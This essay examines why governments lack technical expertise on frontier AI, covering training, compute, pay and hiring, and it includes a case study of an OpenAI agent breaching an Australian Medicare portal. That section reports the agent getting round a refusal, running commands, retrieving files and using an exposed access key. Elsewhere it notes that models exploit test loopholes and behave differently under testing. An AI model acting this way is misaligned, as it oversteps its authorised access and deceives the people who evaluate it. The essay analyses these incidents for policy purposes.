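# The government expertise gap in frontier AI and the case for publicly funded research labs

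## How frontier AI systems are made and what governments must decide about them

The government expertise gap in frontier AI is the difference between the technical knowledge governments need to make decisions about the most capable AI systems and the knowledge their own staff have. A frontier system is an AI model, together with the software around it, that is among the most capable at a given date. A few companies, the private frontier labs, train nearly all of these systems. Governments regulate and buy them, and some also examine them through testing institutes. These are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, that study models made by others and do not train frontier systems themselves. A more ambitious proposal is a publicly funded lab, a research organisation that would get most of its money from the state and build its own frontier systems. Whether such a lab would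 narrow the gap depends on what building these systems involves and what officials have to decide.

### From raw data to a finished product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes development as a series of stages that overlap in practice, with different firms sometimes handling different stages. A developer starting from scratch now needs hundreds of millions of dollars to reach the frontier.

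Developers begin by collecting text, images, audio and computer code, much of it from the internet. They then remove duplicates, filter out harmful or private material and put the rest into a standard form. For a language model, that means splitting text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Software does a good deal of this work, but people still do much of the labelling.

Developers also need chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics but which also suit the arithmetic of AI. Google also designs its own equivalent, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A frontier training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips as a single machine for weeks or months. Developers split the model and the data across the chips, which must constantly exchange results before the next step can begin, so training depends heavily on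 the cables and switches between them. The same number of chips spread across forty universities would not do the same job, although Bengio and colleagues note that newer methods of spreading work across several data centres have made many AI projects less dependent on one large site. Running a finished model for its users, known as inference, makes different demands on hardware. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Google introduced one TPU for large-scale training and another for inference in April 2026.

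The model that runs on these chips is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Its weights, often called parameters, are the numbers that set the strength of each connection between units. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the developer feeds text through the network and has it predict each next token. An algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, in essence a very large file of numbers. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, so stealing the weights amounts to stealing the model. Engineers do not write these numbers by hand, and they cannot confidently predict what the model will do even if they can read all of them.

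A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with three more questions. Post-training makes it useful, partly through further training on worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and programming, from automatic checks of whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests. Developers have used automatic checks to train reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computation each time they run. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of progress since January 2025 to post-training and to this extra computation at the time of use. They also describe distillation, a shortcut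 in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation spreads existing abilities cheaply, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy.

Testing continues throughout this process. A model evaluation uses a set of tasks and a scoring method to test what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations measure ordinary skill at coding or science. Others test for dangerous capabilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could give novices such help with biological weapons. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the scoring, so a good result before release is weaker evidence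 of safety than it appears.

For deployment, the developer wraps the model in other software, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tools that let the model browse the web or operate a computer. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, filters and tools. Developers can build products with different safeguards on the same model. On 9 June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A company can also keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone may download and run. It can't recall the weights once they are published. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders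 may not know that it exists. After release, developers monitor how people use the system and correct problems.

### How to measure a training run

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. Each operation is one addition or multiplication. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. Computing centres allocate time in GPU-hours, and cloud companies bill by them.

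For pre-training, a rule of thumb connects the size of a model to the work of training it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) gives the usual explanation of the 6. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each weight should change takes about twice as many, which brings the total to about six.

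By this rule, training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × (1 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a round figure used for illustration, it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. The run then takes about 83 GPU-hours, or three and a half days on a single chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same speed, that takes about 14 million GPU-hours, or nearly 1,600 years on one chip, so the work has to be split across a cluster of connected chips. With 10,000 chips, it would take about two months if communication between them took no time.

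The two quantities in the formula tend to rise together. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports experiments on how best to use a fixed amount of compute. Three methods of analysis each indicated that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. A developer who doubles both needs four times the compute.

The rule is only an approximation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, leaves out the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a passage, because it usually came to less than 10% of the total. It also counts only half the parameters of Google's T5 models, because only half process any given token. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the model's attempts,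 another to compare them with a reference model, and then the ordinary training compute. If the two models are the same size, that makes roughly ten operations per parameter for each token instead of six. An estimate from the pre-training formula alone will therefore understate the compute behind a modern reasoning system, and perhaps nobody outside the company knows by how much.

### The companies at the frontier

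In late 2026 the leading private frontier labs are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta also trains large models in the United States, as does xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Baidu.

The ranking of the leading models changes quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model capability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between the start of the year and 18 November, twelve of them in the last six weeks. An official who learned the strengths and weaknesses of the leading models in spring would have had to learn them again by autumn. That official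 also could not have downloaded the newest ones to examine them. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the month's flagship models from the three leading American labs, along with Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, and all of them are closed-weight.

### Five decisions that fall to governments

Governments have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, which AI systems to buy and for which uses, what rules to write, how to respond to an incident, and what to agree on with other states.

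The United States had to make the release decision quickly in June 2026. Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to them, including its own employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow, unlocked the model's cybersecurity abilities in one specific instance, and would draw similar help from rival models already on sale. About two weeks later, the government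 lifted the controls. CyberScoop reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in its own account, and some commentators suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. But tests could largely settle the central disagreement. Someone had to run the method against Fable 5 and its competitors, vary it, and measure how much dangerous capability it gave an attacker beyond what was available elsewhere. A government without people who can do that must rely on the word of the developer or a competitor (Amazon, which reported the flaw, also sells AI models), or act on suspicion.

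Washington has also tried to make such judgements earlier. An executive order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The American testing institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials have recently been asked to report informally to the White House as well.

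Buying AI systems has produced an equally bitter dispute, though it looks more routine. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon wanted contract terms that allowed "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Much of the dispute is about law and politics, but part of it is about reliability, since a model that drafts memos well may still be unfit to help choose targets. Bengio and colleagues find that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require, and that test results tend to overstate how useful a system will be in practice. A procurement office that relies on the vendor's test scores will therefore tend to overestimate the system's usefulness.

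Rules have to be based on something officials can observe. Belfield describes the most common choice, a threshold of training compute, often 10²⁶ FLOP, above which a developer must meet extra duties, such as notifying the government before a large run or sharing safety test results. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10²⁵. Regulators would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but those often come to light only after training, whereas a developer can estimate compute in advance. As more of the improvement in models comes from post-training, distillation and computation during use, two models with the same training compute can differ widely in what they can do, so someone in government has to notice when the threshold no longer covers the right models.

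A rule about release also misses models that a company runs only for its own staff. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) warns that labs may not disclose what those models can do, and calls for the president to use existing defence-production powers to survey the labs every quarter. Even when companies accept duties, officials must judge how well they carry them out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the signatories of a voluntary White House accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Two companies could meet those deadlines with standards of very different quality.

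When something goes wrong, officials need to know whether the fault lies in the weights, a filter, the software that gives the model its tools, or a customer's setup, because the remedy depends on the answer. A company can change a filter quickly, retraining takes longer, and a flaw in an open-weight model may stay in circulation indefinitely. Sometimes officials must first decide whether there is an emergency at all. At the December meeting, the White House and the companies repeated a government assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies concerning cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". To reach such an assessment independently, a government needs mathematicians who can check the discoveries and engineers who know which systems depend on the encryption in question.

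Governments that make agreements about AI with other states need a way to verify compliance. Belfield proposes an international agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and a treaty that would let only countries with certified oversight import the most advanced chips. There is some reason for optimism because one to three companies control many of the steps in the chip supply chain, while each of the controlled nuclear goods that Belfield compares it with has six to 59 manufacturers. One possible check on undeclared training runs is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. A government would want its own engineers to try to cheat such a scheme before relying on it for security.

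With some earlier technologies of this importance, governments could put such questions to people they were already paying. The US Army funded the Manhattan Project's laboratories, where many of the era's leading nuclear physicists worked. Engineers at the British Post Office, then a government department, built the Colossus computers for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic general-purpose computers, at the University of Pennsylvania. Public grants also supported much of the academic research behind modern AI, but companies developed the frontier systems themselves, using private money to hire the researchers and build the computing clusters. An official who wants to know what one of these systems can do often has to start by asking the company that sells it.

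## What it means for a government to understand a frontier system

An official who asks a company about its system may get an incomplete answer, or may get a complete one and not know how to interpret it. Complaints about governments' lack of AI expertise often conflate these two problems, which have different remedies. A law can require a company to hand over its records within days, but officials need longer than that to develop the expertise to evaluate them.

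### Five kinds of knowledge

The most basic kind of understanding is general literacy. A literate official knows roughly what a language model is, that it can state falsehoods fluently, and that confidential papers do not belong in a public chatbot. Most civil servants need little more than this, and companies willingly teach it. IT Brief Australia describes a workshop in which OpenAI helped Australian public servants build small tools for administrative work, with attention to privacy and human review. The participants presumably got better at using the product but learned much less about how to check the company's claims about it.

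To buy and use AI systems well, a department needs people who can tell which tasks suit a tool, write the contract, and notice when staff start using the tool for something nobody has approved. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has more enthusiasm for AI than skill in managing it. Its inspector general counted 10,997 active users over 90 days on one of the department's internal discussion sites about AI (VA OIG, 2026). Clinical staff get general training in the department's chat tools, which their makers did not design for clinical use, but the department does not centrally evaluate the prompts those staff write. TechTarget, reporting on the same review, adds that the department cannot measure how widely staff use the tools for clinical care and documentation. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that results in government depend heavily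 on routines and accountability as well as on the quality of the model. The article is a synthesis with no new data, but the evidence from the veterans' hospitals fits its argument well.

Testing a system from outside is a separate skill. The tester designs tasks, runs the model on them many times with different prompts and tools, and works out what a low score means. This requires people who know programming, statistics, and the dangerous subject being tested, such as virology or network security.

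Practical knowledge of training lets an engineer choose the mix of data, notice a few hours into a run that something is going wrong, and tell a bug from a bad idea. An official who will never train a model can still use this knowledge, for example to judge whether a hostile user could strip the safeguards from an open-weight model in an afternoon or would need months.

Finally, there are facts about a particular system, such as what data it was trained on, how it scored on the company's private tests, or what it did on the company's servers on a given day. Even an expert cannot deduce these from general knowledge. An outsider needs access, which can range from an ordinary customer account to a version without safeguards, the weights, or the training records.

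Strictly speaking, the expertise gap concerns skills, namely literacy, use, testing and training. A government can lack these skills without having a serious shortage of facts, and vice versa.

### Access without expertise, and expertise without access

Suppose a company reports that its new model wrote a working exploit for 12% of the software flaws in a test, and the ministry's limit for release is 20%. Ruth, a lawyer at the ministry, has every document the company holds, including the full test transcripts, but she has never run a model. She approves the release because 12% is below the limit.

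Daniel, in the next office, trained models at a private frontier lab until two years ago, but he has only the press release. He wants to know how many attempts the model had at each flaw. An attacker can try again after a failure and can usually tell when an exploit has worked, so a score from single attempts may understate the danger. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

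1 − (1 − 0.12)¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

or 72%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that fails on a hard flaw once will probably fail on it again, so the true figure is lower and may be much lower. Daniel could start to work it out from the transcripts. Ruth has them, and doesn't know that there is anything to work out.

Giving Ruth more documents or Daniel more experience would not help them, so a government can increase access without increasing expertise, or the reverse. Over time, though, each affects the other. Daniel knows which records to ask for, whereas a company could send Ruth large numbers of irrelevant ones without her noticing. Daniel's knowledge is already two years old, and without access it will become outdated because the leading model changes several times a year.

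Some policy proposals distinguish between information and the expertise to use it. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* lists powers to gather information from companies separately from the capacity to test models before deployment. Frazier and Rozenshtein propose a quarterly survey of the labs to collect facts, and also support the AI Talent Act, a bill to bring more AI experts into the federal government. A government that adopted only the survey would have much more information but no additional experts to interpret it.

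The five decisions that fall to governments draw on these kinds of knowledge in different proportions.

| Decision | Expertise it needs most | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is too dangerous to release | Testing, with some knowledge of training to judge how easily a user could undo the safeguards | A version without safeguards; the company's own test results |
| Which systems to buy, and for what | Use and buying, plus testing on the department's own tasks | Error rates; how the vendor handles data |
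| What rules to write | Knowledge of training, to choose measures that developers cannot easily sidestep | Training compute; results from several companies, including on internal models |
| How to respond to an incident | Testing, plus ordinary cybersecurity | Logs of what the system did; which model and safeguards were running |
| What to agree with other states | Knowledge of training and of chips | Where the chips are; records of large training runs |

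A department can do the most by itself in procurement, because it can test a product on its own paperwork before signing a contract. Incidents are the hardest to prepare for, because a company may have the facts without yet realising there is an incident.

### The Medicare portal

That happened in Australia on 19 June 2026, Australian time, when an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the incident happened during "internal training and evaluation". *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had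 trouble getting the figure, it found a way into the non-public side of the portal, ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote some files, all apparently in search of the same statistic. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of what happened next, based on emails tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox, and on 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. The news did not reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the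 AI Safety Institute, Australia's testing institute, until nine days after the email.

From June to August the company itself did not know. The evidence was in its own records, among "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but nobody had looked. Few organisations have more expertise in AI agents than OpenAI, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. If OpenAI could set up this monitoring by October, it could probably have had at least some of it in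 June.

For the four weeks from 12 August to 10 September, the Australian government did not know about the breach that OpenAI had already discovered, and no number of experts in Canberra would have changed that. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI had no clear duty to hurry. In The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report, both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that notifying the government was at their discretion. High-level contact did not get the information to the government sooner either. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia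 data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, but the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach only after the email was passed up from the public inbox.

The government had its own failures, and they had little to do with frontier AI. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated legacy system. The flaw let an outsider run commands on the server without an account or password, and ordinary security testing looks for flaws of this kind. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the intrusion for almost three months, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why. In the nine days after the email, routine procedures failed. The government by then had the essential facts and people who could make sense of them, but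 many of those people worked in a different building from the one where the facts were held.

Expertise mattered more once the incident was widely known, because someone had to judge whether the company's account was right. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Marles described the activity on three other government sites as "entirely normal", but according to Gibson, the company later said that agents had found an exposed access key to a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve data, and had tried and failed to get round access controls at another agency. A government that relied on the first accounts would have taken the incidents too lightly, and only its own investigators could have corrected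 those accounts independently.

Other questions require knowledge of AI in particular, such as why this model treated a refusal as an obstacle to get round, and whether it would do so again after OpenAI's changes. Rebecca Johnson, who specialises in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in The Straits Times that tests should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they complete the task. Testing this model that way would have required access as well as skill. It was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a testing institute could have examined every OpenAI product on the market and still missed it. A head of safeguards at Anthropic told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. That may well be true, but without access to the records the government had no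 obvious way to check.

Australia's official remedies so far focus on access. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and another was to explore protections for people who disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Reporting rules would have shortened the four weeks of silence, but they would not have revealed the breach before OpenAI found it. Albanese has also promised a regulator that will independently evaluate models, but a statute cannot supply the testers it will need. The government has not published the review's findings, so it is unknown how much blame the review assigns to missing information and how much to missing expertise.

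### Know-how that people pick up from each other

Some skills are harder to learn because nobody has fully written them down. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge, and people learn it by doing the work alongside people who already have it. If training frontier systems depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a government can't get it by demanding documents or sending officials on a course.

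The classic evidence comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, in *The TEA Set: Tacit Knowledge and Scientific Networks* (1974). Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser, after a Canadian defence laboratory had made one work. Every group that succeeded had personal contact with people who had built a working laser. Published articles alone were not enough, and neither was advice from a go-between who had not built one. Even good contact did not guarantee success. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins gives the example of a wire between two components. The laser failed if the wire was too long, but circuit diagrams do not show wire length, and the early builders did not realise that it mattered.

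Collins also found that some of the scientists were deliberately secretive, answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing else. Some of what looks like tacit knowledge may therefore be ordinary information that its owners prefer to keep to themselves, and for that part access is the right remedy. The study was also small and covered an early stage of the device's development, before laboratories could buy a TEA laser.

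Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if designing and testing nuclear weapons stopped for long enough, the skill could die out with its holders, and a later generation would have to reinvent it. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who used elaborate computer programs to predict how a bomb would behave. The programs were approximations, and the designers relied on judgement, much of it formed through nuclear tests, to decide when to trust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi also studied countries that built the bomb after the United States. The Soviet Union had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet both needed years of further work. This historical evidence is weaker than the interviews, because producing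 the plutonium accounts for much of the delay.

Model training leaves a far better record than either of these cases. Collins's scientists could not pass on the length of a wire if they did not know it mattered, but the configuration files and code of a training run contain nearly every setting, important or not. A team with the same code, data and chips should be able to repeat the run and get a similar model, and a team with the weights does not need to. Collins's main finding therefore mostly does not apply to copying an existing system.

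It carries over better to making the next system. The code contains the choice the developers made, but often no record of the twenty they rejected, or why. MacKenzie and Spinardi's designers are the closer parallel here. They too worked largely with software, could run few full-scale tests, and had to judge which small-scale results would hold at full scale. Developers of frontier systems try ideas on small models, then use the results to decide how to do a very expensive training run.

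Written records can capture much of this knowledge. Meta researchers published a logbook and code for their large language model OPT-175B, and *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures. When training became unstable, the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and made smaller adjustments to the weights. Anyone can learn that remedy from the records, but knowing when to use it, while computing time costs thousands of dollars an hour, probably takes practice. A fair test would give one team a lab's complete code and logs, give another team the same material plus three of the lab's engineers, and compare how well each trained a new model. Until someone runs that test, the evidence that tacit knowledge is important in training consists of analogies and the testimony of people who have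 that knowledge, some of whom benefit if it seems rare.

*Absorptive Capacity: A New Perspective on Learning and Innovation* (1990), by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, describes a related problem for organisations. Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. Cohen and Levinthal argued that firms build it largely through their own research, which produces inventions and also helps them understand everyone else's. They tested this on about 1,700 business units of American manufacturers, using spending figures from the 1970s and a survey of research managers. Firms raised their own research spending more in response to useful outside knowledge when it came from basic science, which is harder to apply than applied science, as one would expect if they were spending partly in order to learn.

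The result supports the idea that a government that does no technical work of its own will struggle to understand other people's, but the evidence is indirect. Cohen and Levinthal measured firms' research spending and inferred the learning from it. The firms also wanted profitable products, whereas a regulator may only need to know whether a claim is true. Finally, the figures don't show how similar an organisation's own work must be to the work it wants to understand. Running tests or training small models might be enough, or training a full frontier system might be necessary, as some advocates of a public lab maintain.

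Cohen and Levinthal also made a point that applies more directly to governments: an organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees know. It also depends on how knowledge moves between the people who meet the outside world and the people who can use what they bring back. A few brilliant specialists do little good if nobody passes them the information. In September 2026, Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose job was to monitor, test and analyse new models, did not know for nine days that one of them had broken into Medicare's statistics portal.

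## Why governments lack technical expertise in frontier AI

Governments attract and keep nuclear engineers, epidemiologists and codebreakers, but they have mostly struggled to do the same with specialists in frontier AI. The causes include low pay, which is the usual explanation, as well as hiring rules, a shortage of computing power, company secrecy and political upheaval. At the American testing institute, upheaval seems to have done at least as much harm as low pay.

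### Pay

Most white-collar employees of the US government are on the General Schedule, a pay scale that the law caps at the salary of mid-ranking political appointees. The cap was $195,200 in 2025 and rose 1% to about $197,200 for 2026. Managers can offer little more to an engineer who has reached it.

Companies rarely publish what they pay, but American firms must state a base salary when they apply for a foreign worker's visa. Business Insider collected these filings for several AI labs in 2025. The filings leave out stock, which is often the larger part of the package, but The Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's stock awards late that year.

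| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| US civil servant at the General Schedule ceiling, 2026 | about $197,200 |
| Technical staff at OpenAI, 2025 visa filings | $292,115 on average, up to $530,000, before stock |
| Technical staff at Anthropic, 2025 visa filings | $387,500 on average, up to $690,000, before stock |
| Average stock award per OpenAI employee, 2025 | about $1.5 million |

An OpenAI employee with the average salary and stock award would make about nine times the federal pay ceiling. This is a rough figure because the two averages cover different groups of staff and the shares are worth that much only while the company's valuation holds. A few people earn far more. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, enough to fund the American testing institute for 25 years at its present budget.

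A US criminal statute also bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, so a researcher who owns shares in a private frontier lab generally can't test that lab's models. Those shares can be hard to sell, and staff who leave early usually forfeit any they have not yet earned. As a result, the people best qualified to examine frontier systems often have to give up the most to do so for the government.

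Some researchers still accept government jobs. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, joined the American institute in 2024, and Britain has also recruited testers from the leading labs. Pay ceilings can also be changed. In 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security design its own pay system for cybersecurity staff, and the resulting system allowed salaries of up to $332,100 in special cases. The department didn't launch it until November 2021, a delay that had more to do with administration than with money.

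The pay gap is widest for people who have trained frontier systems, and it is only part of the reason ministries lack people who can design sound tests. Much of the skill needed for testing exists among academics and security researchers, for whom a government salary may not be a pay cut. Universities, for example, pay much less than private labs such as OpenAI.

### Hiring rules and nationality

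The US government took an average of 101 days to fill a job in the 2023 fiscal year, against a target of 80. Much of the problem is how agencies select candidates. Traditionally, a personnel officer with no background in the field screens the applications, often by searching for phrases from the job advertisement and accepting applicants' ratings of their own skills. A candidate who has debugged a training run on thousands of chips may therefore lose to one who has copied phrases from the advertisement into a CV.

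Work that touches on weapons or intelligence also requires a security clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most American background investigations. In 2024 it took around eight months to process a typical top-secret case, which is longer than most applicants with other offers will wait.

Citizenship requirements rule out many candidates. With narrow exceptions, the United States gives clearances only to its own citizens, and agencies can generally appoint only citizens and nationals to the competitive civil service. Much of the AI workforce comes from other countries. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022, using the country of each researcher's first degree as a sign of origin. Among top-tier researchers at American institutions, 38% had taken that degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some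 of the foreign-educated researchers have since become citizens, so the proportion a federal agency may not hire is smaller than the foreign-educated share, though still large.

Governments have serious reasons to vet testers, who may handle a model without its safeguards or details of how to make a pathogen. A foreign intelligence service would want both. But much testing involves nothing classified, so a government that applies its strictest vetting rule to every post loses talent unnecessarily.

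Governments can hire quickly when they want to, so hiring rules alone don't explain their lack of AI expertise. In December 2023 the US personnel office let agencies skip several normal steps when hiring for AI jobs, and by July 2024 the Biden administration said it had brought in more than 200 AI specialists. Many of them went to help agencies use AI, which takes different skills from testing frontier systems, but the civil service had still bypassed its usual procedures within months of being told to.

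### Computing power to practise on

People learn to train and test models by doing it, and that takes chips. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, who fears that advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. He sponsors a bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives American researchers and students computing time, data and training. A House committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026.

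NAIRR has supported more than 600 projects in two years, but Frazier and Rozenshtein say it meets only a fraction of the demand. They cite an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the private sector invests roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar allocated to NAIRR. This ratio overstates the gap in research, because it compares a small pilot with everything companies spend on AI, including the data centres that serve their customers. A better comparison may be with what the government's own advisers recommended. The National Security Commission on AI called for $32 billion for non-defence AI research by the 2026 fiscal year, and actual spending has been about a tenth of that.

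Since NAIRR mainly serves universities, a shortage there affects governments indirectly, by reducing the number of people outside companies who have worked with large models and might apply for public jobs. A shortage inside government has a more direct effect. A testing team without enough chips makes fewer attempts at each task and tries fewer tools, so it can judge less reliably what a determined user could make the model do.

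Training a small model, however, is cheap. The 1-billion-parameter model described earlier takes about 83 GPU-hours to train, or roughly $250 of computing time at an illustrative $3 an hour, so a ministry could let every technical recruit train one. The United States also owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore, each with tens of thousands of chips suited to AI. These machines are also needed for other work, and El Capitan is mainly for nuclear weapons research. The lack of computing power that has kept officials from gaining experience of training at the frontier therefore does not explain why so few have trained any model at all.

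### Company secrecy

Private labs used to publish much more. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training method and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model size, hardware, training compute and method of building the dataset, citing competition and safety. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, want information about how AI advances and how far companies have automated their own research, but they find that most of it falls under no disclosure requirement.

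Secrecy about frontier AI first deprives governments of information. Over time, it also weakens the skills of government researchers, because the papers they relied on to keep up with the field now leave out the important parts.

In their case for openness, Fist and colleagues argue that publishing industry-wide technical measures would do little harm, since most frontier companies in the United States and China probably understand them already. If they are right, secrecy has not kept this knowledge from competitors with capable staff, who can run experiments, hire from one another and work out what a rival must have done. A government without such staff learns much less from the same limited public information, so part of the expertise gap that seems to come from secrecy actually comes from the other causes.

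That argument has limits. As the Medicare breach showed, even skilled people cannot learn what only a company's own records contain, and secrecy almost fully explains why governments lack facts of that kind.

### Political instability

A technical office takes years to build and can lose its staff in weeks. Newcomers learn the undocumented parts of the job from colleagues, so when a team breaks up, its replacement has to start again with only the documents. This instability can also deter candidates. A researcher who would accept a large pay cut for five years of useful work may refuse it for a post that could disappear after the next election.

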